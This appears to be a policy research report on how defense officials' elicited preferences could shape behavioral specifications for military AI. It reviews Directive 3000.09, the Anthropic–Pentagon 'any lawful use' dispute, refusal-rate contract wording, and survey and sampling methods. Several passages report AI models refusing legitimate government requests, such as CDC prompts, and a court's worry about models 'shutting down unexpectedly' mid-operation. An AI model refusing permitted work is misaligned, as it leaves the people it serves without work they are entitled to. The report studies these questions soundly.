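# Eliciting Defense Officials' Preferences to Set Specifications for Military AI

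## Who sets limits on military AI now, and what asking officials could add

A behavioral specification is a written statement of how an AI system should act, including what it must refuse. Developers use it to train or test the system. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic write specifications for their large language models, the text-trained AI systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, mostly with the general public in mind. These specifications suit soldiers and intelligence analysts poorly, because much of their ordinary work, such as studying a nerve agent or planning an air strike, resembles what a consumer model should refuse. Someone has to decide what a model should do for these users, and one option is to ask defense officials carefully and turn their answers into rules that a model can follow.

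Elicitation is a planned procedure for drawing out what people believe or prefer. Risk analysts have used it with experts for decades. Nobody appears to have published a test of a deployed model whose specification drew on serving officials' elicited preferences, so most of the evidence on how well this approach might work comes from other fields.

A refusal is when a model declines a request on grounds of safety or policy. The consumer version of ChatGPT refuses to help rank targets for drone strikes, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). Models also refuse people who have good reasons to ask. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Anthropic then worked with the government to fix the problem,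 according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

An acceptable-use policy is a supplier's or customer's set of rules on what people may use a system for. It binds people, usually through a contract, and does not change how the model behaves. For example, Anthropic's terms for military users of Claude Gov, its line of models for national security work, banned certain uses, but the company had no technical means of enforcing the ban and could not see the military's prompts. A red line, meaning a use or action ruled out whatever the expected benefit, can be written into a contract or trained into a model. A contractual red line depends on the customer keeping a promise, while a trained one depends on the model recognizing the forbidden request.

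### Where the limits come from today

The oldest limits come from the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war and is not specific to AI. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects, take feasible precautions, and hold back when the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate. Military authorities add rules of engagement, which are orders on when and how their forces may use force. These are often stricter than the law, since a commander may have political or practical reasons to forbid a lawful strike. Both the law and the rules of engagement apply to people, so an officer who relies on software to pick a target must still comply with them.

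The Department of Defense's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It distinguishes autonomous weapon systems, which once activated can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator, from semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The think tank CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop", though people often assume the directive does one or the other. That version required developers to go through a demanding senior review unless they qualified for an exemption.

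The directive requires that weapons let operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase with no formal definition. US diplomats described it in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). The same article describes a case where vagueness causes a problem. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. The definition of a "specific target group" doesn't settle whether the swarm may hunt them down one at a time.

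Software that works upstream of the weapon fits existing definitions even less well. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that programs that fuse sensor data and select targets should count as weapon systems in their own right, which would require a new definition.

A new definition may be coming. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that (DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). In a letter a week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it would limit the risks if a revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed human judgment over the use of force. The deadline was September 3, but no news report of a new text seems to have followed, so the 2023 version may still be in force. If the Pentagon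 waives the directive for a weapon, by law it must tell Congress and explain why within 30 days, according to AGORA, a database of AI legislation.

The Pentagon also has five ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020 after an advisory board consulted on them. Its AI is to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Department of the Air Force lists a 2021 memorandum and a later implementation plan for putting such principles into practice, though it is unclear how far programs follow this kind of guidance. The principles are so broad that they give a model very little guidance on how to handle a particular request. They may also be dropped. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered that all existing AI guidance align with a new strategy, and Defense One (2026) noted that the strategy had dropped the language of "responsible AI".

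### The dispute over "any lawful use"

That leaves suppliers' terms, which became the focus of dispute in 2026. Anthropic's terms for the military were by then fairly loose. They permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Nobody objected at first, and with both bans in place the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

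In fall 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's in-house AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. Hegseth then extended the demand to every contract for AI services. In a strategy memorandum of January 9, the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, gave its acquisition chief 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to these contracts. The memorandum also called for models free of usage-policy constraints that might limit lawful military applications. According to Defense One's interpretation, AI now has to meet only the legal standard that the department applies to force in general.

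Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. According to an account of the meeting that the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns "understandable" and then said the department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk if it did not accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on February 27. Hegseth also threatened to do what seems like the opposite, which was to declare the company essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company.

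Hegseth used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The older law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin heard the case under that law in San Francisco and on August 27 ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it due process, and that Anthropic did not meet the statutory definition. The government's behavior also seemed inconsistent with its stated fear. On March 4, a day after the formal designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael was still exchanging contract drafts with Amodei and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin did say that the department is free to choose whichever AI vendor it likes.

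The other designation rested on a 2018 supply chain security law, and challenges to it go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. On September 25 that court upheld the designation by two votes to one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The label bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a national security risk. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Katsas also cited the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

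How much weight that fear deserves is debatable. In the San Francisco case, the government repeatedly cited refusals the CDC encountered, which came from the commercial model, not Claude Gov. At the May hearing in Washington, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But every rival's model is also a black box, and the government conceded in Lin's court that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box AI.

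Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, Constantin (2026) reported in mid-October in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) published *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* Morse thought a rehearing was likely because in three major cases since 2018 the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive.

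### Who should decide

Hegseth complained that a supplier with usage restrictions holds "veto power" over military operations. Michael gave an example in a court declaration. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the red lines. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank on the government's side, Thayer (2026) argued more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor that keeps control over lawful uses of a mission-critical system creates uncertainty that the military shouldn't have to accept. The appeals court majority likewise left it to the President and the Secretary of War to balance the risks.

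In its February statement, Anthropic accepted that the department "makes military decisions". Amodei claimed no general right to make them and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The company defended its ban on lethal autonomous warfare on the narrower ground that it knows how its own models fail and judged that Claude could not yet do this job reliably. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company's rehearing petition also raises a concern about precedent, that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

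The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks Congress should decide the matter. It cited Lin's earlier remark that disputes over surveillance, autonomous weapons and the extent of lawful use are "not for this Court to answer in this litigation". That seems right. Whichever way a rehearing goes, the judges will rule on what the government may do to a supplier and leave open what a military model should refuse.

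Serving officials, apart from the few at the top, are nearly absent from all this. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from former service secretaries, retired senior officers and former national security officials. These people have left office and chose to take a side in a lawsuit, so their briefs don't show whether most targeting officers and military lawyers now in uniform agree with them.

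### "Minimal refusal rates"

OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon contained something closer to a behavioral specification, though a very crude one. The Intercept obtained a version of the contract through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. That version listed "OpenAI Mission Models" among the things the company was to test and refine, and defined them as models designed for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates".

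OpenAI denies ever agreeing to this. Its spokesperson said the document was an earlier draft from the department, and that OpenAI had rejected the wording and the department had agreed to remove it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase appears in no active contract with the company. But The Intercept had asked only for final, executed documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed version, withdrew that confirmation hours later, and eventually said it was not final. The denials may well be true, but outsiders can't check them because the government blacked out the matching section of the agreement OpenAI signed on February 27.

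According to OpenAI, though, the department did propose the wording, and it would make a poor specification regardless of who signed it. A refusal rate measures only how often a model refuses, so it falls whether the model stops refusing to summarize reports on enemy artillery or stops refusing to help plan the shelling of a hospital. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that the phrase probably meant few safeguards or none. A usable rule would have to list which requests the model should stop refusing and which it should keep refusing, and the people who make such requests as part of their job are the obvious ones to ask.

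### Law, fact and value

Asking officials "is this use acceptable?" would not be very informative, because it combines a legal question (whether the use is permitted), a factual one (how often the system will err), and a value judgment (whether that error rate is tolerable).

An AI system can search drone video, intercepted messages and satellite images and propose strike targets for officers to approve. A military lawyer can work out whether forces may attack the type of site it proposes, what checks the law requires before an attack, whose approval the rules of engagement require, and whether Directive 3000.09 covers the software. When lawyers disagree on these questions, they disagree about what texts and precedents mean.

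Establishing the facts takes different people and some arithmetic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system nominates 200 sites a week and 4 percent of them are civilian. That makes eight wrong nominations. If the reviewing officers catch three in four, two get through. Testers could measure, or experts could estimate, the system's error rate in bad weather or once the enemy starts using decoys, and the officers' catch rate at the end of a long shift. They could do the same for the error rate of the all-human process that the system would replace, which is easy to forget.

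Whether two a week is tolerable depends on how much worse it is to nominate a civilian site than to miss a military one, which the data don't show. If it is *k* times as bad, and *p* is the probability that a given site is military, then nominating the site has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *k* and passing it over has an expected loss of *p*. Nomination therefore makes sense only when *p* is greater than *k* / (*k* + 1). An official who sets *k* at 19 wants the system to nominate a site only above 95 percent confidence, while one who sets it at 99 wants a threshold of 99 percent. These two can agree on every fact about the software and still write different specifications. An official with a red line rejects the formula and holds, for example, that a machine should never nominate a hospital, however high *p* is.

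The boundaries leak, admittedly. "Excessive" harm and "feasible" precautions are legal terms that call for a value judgment each time somebody applies them. Hegseth's January memorandum tells the department to treat moving too slowly as a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment", which is a forecast and a weighing of harms in one sentence. (Alignment here means how well a model's behavior matches what people want of it.)

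Still, the split makes the Anthropic dispute easier to follow. Amodei's objection to lethal autonomous warfare was mostly factual, so tests could provide relevant evidence. His objection to mass surveillance was mostly about values, since it applied even where the law allowed the practice. Hegseth answered both by talking about authority. An "any lawful use" clause settles the legal question and leaves the factual and value questions to the department, without specifying how it will answer them. Officials who run targeting cells or review intelligence could help answer them, because they know which errors their procedures catch and deal with the consequences of those they miss. Their answers would not settle who has the authority to decide, which remains a matter for Congress, the President and the courts.

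Structured expert elicitation is a well-tried way to answer factual questions. It follows a fixed protocol for choosing experts, questioning them and combining their answers. People can come to trust it because the answers can eventually be checked against the facts. Organizers include seed questions, whose true answers they know or will soon learn, to score each expert's calibration, which is how closely the probabilities an expert states match how often the statements turn out true. They can then give better-calibrated experts more weight.

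Organizers can't score officials' answers about *k* this way, because no later event will show that 19 was correct and 99 was a mistake. That leaves them without a score for weighting one official's answer above another's. Averaging tends to cancel out errors in estimates, but here it may only produce a ratio that nobody on the panel believes in. And being superb at predicting error rates doesn't entitle a colonel to a bigger say in how many errors are acceptable. Methods for eliciting values may still work, but organizers have to judge them by other tests, such as whether officials give the same answer a month later and whether they stand by it after hearing the facts and the best case against it.

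## Choosing whom to ask

Whom to ask depends on whether the question is about law, fact or value. With an AI system that nominates 200 sites a week as targets, intelligence analysts know how far to trust the drone video and intercepted messages behind a nomination, and may know which buildings the software tends to mistake for barracks. Operators, who use the system on shift, know how carefully anyone checks its output at four in the morning. Military lawyers know the law and the rules of engagement, and some have reviewed earlier strikes that went wrong. Civilian policy officials write the department's directives and worry about consequences that a targeting cell rarely sees, such as escalation.

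Commanders answer for the outcome, including for any of their own soldiers who die because nobody struck a missile battery in time. They don't all share Hegseth's enthusiasm for speed, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026). According to Tech Jacks Solutions' (2026) summary of the reporting, Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, insists on "human-in-the-loop confidence" before the military uses AI in lethal settings. A panel of commanders could therefore give quite different answers depending on who picked its members.

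Allied officers may have to act on the same target lists under different national laws. French Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's transformation command, wants officers "to be able to critique what we see from AI", according to Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026).

Legislators usually know much less about targeting, but they can make a limit binding. In its summary of the *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), Senator Slotkin's office argued that some decisions must stay under human control "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making", which is a red line in the strict sense. The bill would ban three military uses of AI, including launching nuclear weapons and spying on Americans. Lawmakers also considered using the annual defense policy bill to forbid autonomous systems from killing without human authorization, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers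 Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*.

The public pays for these systems and may end up under surveillance by them, but the people who live near the 200 sites have the most at stake. The Israeli military used software called Lavender to propose targets in Gaza. According to Just Security, operators reportedly often treated its recommendations like human decisions. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the way the military used Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders had accepted. If so, the commanders had in effect chosen a value of *k*, how bad a wrong nomination is relative to a missed one, on behalf of the people of Gaza.

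Organizers can't survey the civilians of a future war zone. They could instead ask refugees from past wars or people who investigate civilian deaths. These are imperfect stand-ins, but without them the panel might not discuss harm to civilians at all.

A supplier's engineers should probably brief the panel, since they know best how the model fails. Amodei acknowledged the "basic unpredictability" of AI models in remarks that WBUR (2026) broadcast. But the engineers probably should not sit on the panel, because their employer has a contract to win or lose.

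### Expert panels and representative samples

Organizers can choose people for their knowledge, or choose a group that resembles some larger population. The UK Ministry of Defence's ethics advisory panel is a clear example of choosing for knowledge. The ministry's *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025) list a professor of applied ethics, the head of an analytics company, a co-founder of the campaign group Article 36, and an exchange officer from the Pentagon's AI office who attended in a personal capacity. This group is not a cross-section of Britain or of the ministry, so it can support a claim such as "people who know the subject from several sides found these problems with the policy", but not "most defense officials agree".

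Organizers need a random sample to make the second kind of claim. Citizens' assemblies are meant to combine random selection with discussion. Members of the public, chosen by random sampling designed to reflect the wider population, study an issue and recommend policy (Edinburgh Futures Institute, *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*). This is hard to achieve because few people can spare the time. EPFL AI Center (2025) described its Swiss assembly on AI as only as representative as four full days in person allowed, and ran a survey beforehand to get a broader picture of opinion.

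Defense organizations have an advantage over pollsters because they hold a list of everyone who works for them. In principle, the Pentagon could draw 400 targeting officers at random from its personnel records and send them the same 20 questions. An expert panel could work on the questions first, so that the survey doesn't leave out a case that any experienced lawyer would have raised. The panel's variety matters more than its size for this task, and organizers can stop adding members once new ones no longer raise new points.

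### Whose preferences should count

Some people think the users of military AI should have the main say over it. Plummer (2025), in *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted*, argues that everyone wants "trustworthy" AI but that the word means something different in each office. Engineers would look for resistance to tampering and good results in the lab. Lawyers, political appointees and compliance officers would look for explanations and a human in the loop, which Plummer thinks mostly ensures there is someone to blame. Operators would ask whether they'd stake their lives on the system. Plummer, a former Army officer and defense official, points to radios that passed every laboratory test and then overheated in the field. He wants Congress to require an assessment of operators' trust before an AI system enters production, and the Pentagon's chief AI officer to settle conflicts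 between the definitions.

This argument is persuasive but limited. Plummer suggests asking whether a system works when communications are poor, whether it reduces mental load, whether people can connect it to other command post systems without an engineering degree, and whether it fails gracefully. Operators are well placed to answer these factual questions, but none of them is about what the system should refuse to do. Operators' experience with drone swarms can show whether a swarm can find scattered tanks, but it doesn't settle whether anyone should let the swarm hunt them.

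Plummer also says that adoption would be the measure of trust under the operators' definition. That seems risky, because operators who trust a bad system too much will adopt it as readily as a good one.

In *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, Castro (2026), a vice president at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues for democratic oversight of military AI. Castro sees the dispute as fundamentally about procurement, in which the military may choose what to buy and a company may choose what to sell. But Castro argues that a cabinet secretary and a chief executive shouldn't settle the limits on military AI between themselves, and that if contract pressure can remove a safeguard, everyone will treat safeguards as negotiable. Castro wants Congress to debate the limits openly and write them into law, and the Pentagon to spell out its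 doctrine on human control, auditing and accountability.

The usual objection to relying on Congress is that it is slow, and another is that statutes lack detail. Congress can ban AI from launching nuclear weapons, but it won't decide how a model should respond when an analyst asks it to rank forty suspected arms depots by likely civilian harm. Castro's essay leaves room for officials to settle such details, since officials write doctrine and the essay accepts that the Pentagon should keep ultimate authority over lawful use.

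The two positions are compatible. Plummer's own organization, Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked Congress in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) to set a statutory minimum for human involvement in lethal operations. On this view, elected politicians set the outer limits and operators judge whether a tool works. Most of a behavioral specification falls between the two, and officials' preferences would be most useful there.

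### Whether officials differ from the public

It would matter less whose preferences counted if officials and the public thought alike. The best recent evidence on how soldiers handle AI advice comes from Kahn and colleagues, who tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. To make the groups more alike, they included only members of the public who were 25 or under and had attended university.

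Each participant saw ten aircraft for seven or ten seconds each and used the shape of the wings and tail to classify them as friendly or hostile. In most trials they then got a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right, and whether its source had "undergone extensive testing" or was still in testing.

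In the easier rounds, participants could check the AI's advice by looking carefully. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of these trials, against 9.0 percent for the public. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When the researchers counted only trials in which it was wrong, and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and beliefs about AI, cadets were about half as likely as the public to switch to a wrong answer (8.3 percent against 18.2 percent).

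Cadets were no better than the public at accepting good advice. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI recommendations in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent. These numbers are hard to interpret because the AI was right in roughly half the trials, which would mean that people rejected about nine in ten correct recommendations. The count may include people whose first answer already matched the AI's and so had no reason to switch.

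Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the source was well tested and 4.6 percent when it wasn't, while the public's rates were nearly the same (11.7 and 11.4 percent). This suggests that people with military training may make better use of information about a system's reliability, as a panel on error rates would need to.

There are several reasons to treat these results with caution. Cadets scored 77 percent in the practice rounds, while the public scored 52 percent, barely better than guessing, and so had good reason to take advice. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, which may have affected the comparison. Only 44.6 percent of the invited cadets took part, for a tiny amount of course credit, and they were students of about 22, not senior officers. The experiment measured how people use advice rather than what they would forbid.

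The main evidence on attitudes is a 2022 study by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer, who collected experiments run on both ordinary citizens and elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. Kertzer compared how much each experimental treatment, such as a change in the wording of a scenario, moved the two groups. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Kertzer found that the effects differed significantly in only 19 of 162 cases (about 12 percent). Kertzer also matched 1,504 foreign policy questions from surveys between 1975 and 2018. After adjusting for demographics, Kertzer found that the correlation between elite and public answers ranged from 0.76 to 0.90, depending on the year. Much of the apparent gap came from differences in characteristics such as age and education rather than from elite status itself.

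Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, reanalyzed the data and broadly confirmed both results, but found a weakness in the first. They dropped 23 unsuitable comparisons, such as placebos. Of the 139 that remained, only 28 had a significant effect on the public. A treatment that affects neither group tells us very little about whether elites and citizens respond differently. Among the 28, the two groups' responses differed significantly in 43 percent. That figure probably overstates the gap, because selecting treatments with large effects in one group tends to exaggerate its difference from the other. The true rate is likely between 12 and 43 percent.

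Officials and citizens can also disagree widely despite the high correlations. If officials rated each of ten uses of AI 20 points more favorably than citizens did, the correlation would be perfect, but the two groups would still draw their red lines in different places.

Officials shouldn't guess what the public thinks, either. The political scientist Alexander Furnas found that unelected elites, including government officials, overestimate how much the public agrees with them, according to the Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public* (2024).

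### Public panels on intelligence work

*UK Public Attitudes to National Security Data Processing* (Powell, Oswald and Janjeva, 2025), from a security research center at the UK's Alan Turing Institute, combined a large public poll with a citizens' panel of 33 people. The polling company, Savanta, interviewed 3,035 adults online and weighted their answers to match the UK population, according to its report *Perceptions of Automated Data Sharing for National Security* (2025). It also interviewed an extra 519 people aged 18 to 24 so that their views would show up clearly. A defense survey could similarly interview extra military lawyers, who would otherwise be too few to analyze separately.

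Support for security agencies' use of data was strong overall but weaker among young and vulnerable adults. People opposed sharing data with political parties or companies, and only one in ten supported collecting it for predictive tools, according to Computer Weekly's *AI in national security raises proportionality and privacy concerns*.

Powell and colleagues also found that people did not regard automated processing as inherently less intrusive than a human reading the same material. They cared as much about accuracy and fairness as about intrusion. A panel of intelligence officials might assume that a machine scanning a million messages harms nobody until an analyst opens one, and so write a much looser specification than the public would accept. An earlier report from the same center, by Janjeva, Calder and Oswald (2023), gave security and police agencies a framework for judging how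 intrusive automated analysis is. Agencies can use the public's answers to check whether such a framework weighs the right factors.

The poll also shows the limits of asking the public. Sixty-one percent of respondents said they understood the agencies' work only slightly or not at all, and Powell blamed "James Bond-style fictions" for some of the public's ideas about it. Respondents can still have sound values, but organizers would have to explain a lot before asking them about particular uses.

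The public can answer surprisingly specific questions. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) describes a nationally representative survey in Finland on software that screens travelers for criminals and terrorists. The survey gave people a scenario with a certain number of false alarms and had them trade off security against privacy. The goal was to estimate what false positive rate Finns consider justifiable, which is close to asking them for *k*.

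There is less research on military uses. *Public perceptions of the use of artificial intelligence in Defence* (Hadlington, Karanika-Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes its four focus groups as the first study of the subject. A Belgian citizens' panel on AI skipped defense, partly "because as citizens we are against war", according to Connected by Data's *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI* (2024). Organizers who want public views on military AI may have to convene a group specifically for it, and people who object to war may decline to come.

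### Who ends up on a defense panel

The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* reports that the Pentagon often hides even basic facts about its AI systems, including how well they work, from Congress and the public. People without security clearance must therefore guess at the error rates they are supposed to judge. Cleared people can look these up, but they have passed the institution's vetting and usually built a career inside it. One remedy is to give both groups the same unclassified scenarios with realistic numbers. If the cleared group still answers differently, secret facts about performance are probably not the main reason.

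A survey that relies on volunteers can badly misrepresent the group it invited. Suppose organizers invite 529 officials and 236 reply, the same numbers as in the cadet study, and 177 of those who reply (75 percent) say a model should never nominate a hospital as a target. Support among all 529 could be anywhere from 33 percent, if everyone who didn't reply disagrees, to 89 percent, if they all agree. The true figure is probably far from both extremes, but officials are more likely to answer if they feel strongly about AI or if their superiors told them to. Organizers can narrow the range by following up with a small random sample of those who didn't reply and comparing their answers with the original replies.

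Retired officers are much easier to recruit than serving ones because they can speak freely and have time. But many left before the military began using large language models, so they may never have supervised an operator who used one. Some now work for companies that sell to the Pentagon. Retired officers can help test questions and explain how past limits failed. If they are interviewed in place of serving officers, the organizers should say so and check at least some of the answers with people who are still serving.

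A specification based on answers from one administration's officials could look partisan to the next administration. The Pentagon has dropped the language of "responsible AI", so political appointees asked in 2022 and in 2026 would probably have disagreed about much of what a model should refuse. Career officials change more slowly, though whoever is in charge influences which of them get promoted or put forward for a panel. It would help to include former appointees of both parties, report their answers separately from those of career staff, and repeat the exercise after a change of government.

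### What a panel of twelve can show

Suppose 9 members of a 12-person panel, or 75 percent, say a model should never recommend a strike without human review. If the organizers had agreed to adopt a red line only when at least 75 percent of all targeting officers support it, they might think they had met the threshold.

They haven't shown that, even if they drew the 12 at random. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate which levels of support in the wider group are compatible with a small sample. With *n* people, an observed share *p*, and *z* = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, its limits are

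(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For 9 out of 12 this gives 0.69 ± 0.22, so the share of targeting officers who would say "never" could be anywhere from about 47 to 91 percent. Because that range extends below 50 percent, most of them might disagree.

If 11 of the 12 panelists say "never", the lower limit is still only 65 percent. Only a unanimous panel would get it above the 75 percent threshold, and then only to 76 percent. In a random sample of 100 officers, 84 would have to say "never". If true support were 80 percent, organizers would need to ask about 560 officers to have a four in five chance of showing that it exceeds 75 percent.

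The interval covers only chance variation from random selection. If a general picked the 12, or they volunteered, the real uncertainty is larger and no formula gives its size. Such a panel is still useful for the reasons its members give, including the three who disagreed. They may have thought of a case where waiting for review would get people killed, such as defending a ship against incoming missiles.

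For small specialties, organizers can avoid the sampling problem by asking everyone. If a command has only 40 targeting lawyers, it can ask all 40, and the only remaining uncertainty about their views comes from those who don't reply.

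## Writing questions that limit officials' biases

Suppose again that 9 of 12 panelists say a model should never recommend a strike without human review. Some of them might have answered differently if the organizers had worded the question another way or asked a different question first.

The easiest format to use is the abstract agreement item, such as "AI should never make lethal decisions. Do you agree?" It takes seconds to answer, and organizers can repeat it every year. But people endorse general principles that they drop in particular cases. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, cite an old American survey in which 89 percent of respondents believed in free speech for all "no matter what their views might be", while only 29 percent would let groups like the Nazis and the Ku Klux Klan appear on public television. These answers don't necessarily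 contradict each other, since someone can support free speech without thinking that everybody deserves airtime. But a broadcasting rule based on the 89 percent figure would have allowed appearances that most respondents did not support.

Organizers can present a concrete scenario, with one system in one situation, and ask officials what the system should do. The answers come much closer to a rule a developer could use. However, they may depend on a detail nobody meant to test, such as which country the enemy is, so organizers need several scenarios that differ in one detail at a time.

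A forced-choice question makes respondents pick between two options that each have a drawback, so they can't simply favor both speed and safety. Comparing options can also change people's moral judgments. Bartels (2008) found that when people judged a harmful decision on its own, their approval depended partly on which moral rules they endorsed. When they judged two decisions together, their approval depended on the total harm, regardless of whether someone caused the harm or allowed it. Officials may therefore report more red lines when they see one case at a time. Neither set of answers is obviously better. A model in use handles requests one by one, but people who write a specification are choosing between policies, so it seems sensible to present cases both singly and in pairs.

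### Senior officers' trust in AI

In a conjoint experiment, people rate a series of imaginary systems whose features the researcher varies at random. To estimate how much autonomy matters, the researcher compares the average rating of the fully autonomous systems with that of the systems under shared control. Because the features vary independently, other differences between the two groups should roughly cancel out.

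*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) reports such an experiment, run in October 2023 at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, whose students include many future generals and admirals. Nearly 100 officers gave usable responses, according to Lushenko's own account of the survey, Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*. Each officer read nine scenarios about a large war against a peer adversary in which the Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology. Lushenko varied nine features: the platform (ground, air or space), the purpose, precision, autonomy, civilian deaths, soldiers saved, contribution to the mission, regulation, and which other country had adopted the technology. The officers rated their trust from 1 to 5, and Lushenko rescaled the ratings to 0 to 1, so one step on the original scale equals 0.25.

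| Change in the imaginary system | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| Highest level of civilian deaths instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Maximum instead of moderate precision | +0.11 |
| Full autonomy instead of shared control | −0.09 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| High instead of medium contribution to the mission | +0.05 |

Civilian deaths affected the officers' ratings by far the most. Full autonomy lowered ratings by only about a third of a step, though the officers disliked it more in systems that carried out strikes. The platform and the other adopters made no meaningful difference. Lushenko emphasizes international regulation, but the officers trusted AI under US rules almost as much as under international ones (0.66 against 0.67), so they may have wanted some rules, whether US or international.

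Their written comments may be more useful than the averages to someone drafting a specification. One officer wanted accuracy above 95 percent from strike systems "without a human to hold accountable", which is roughly what an official with a *k* of 19 would ask for. Another would accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many US soldiers.

Organizers who borrow this design should measure something other than trust. Lushenko asked about trust, meaning an expectation that the technology will perform reliably, but an officer can expect a system to work perfectly and still want to forbid it. Averages can also hide absolute objections. The officers' average trust in fully autonomous systems was 0.59, slightly above the midpoint of the scale, which could mean that nearly everyone trusted them a little, or that most trusted them a lot and a few rejected them outright. Each officer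 saw only about three fully autonomous systems, which is too few to tell an absolute objection from a run of unattractive examples.

The paper also presents its results as evidence about strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis. But the officers read about a technology that Army forces use in a war, and Modern War Institute describes the same survey as one about trust on the battlefield. Some of the random combinations were also odd, such as a communications relay that kills civilians. But when officers saw the same scenario before and after the other nine, their answers agreed 87 percent of the time.

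The officers were a convenience sample, and future officers seem to think differently. When Lushenko repeated the survey with nearly 500 cadets, the cadets trusted AI more than the officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when these contributed most to the mission.

### Decisions inside a wargame

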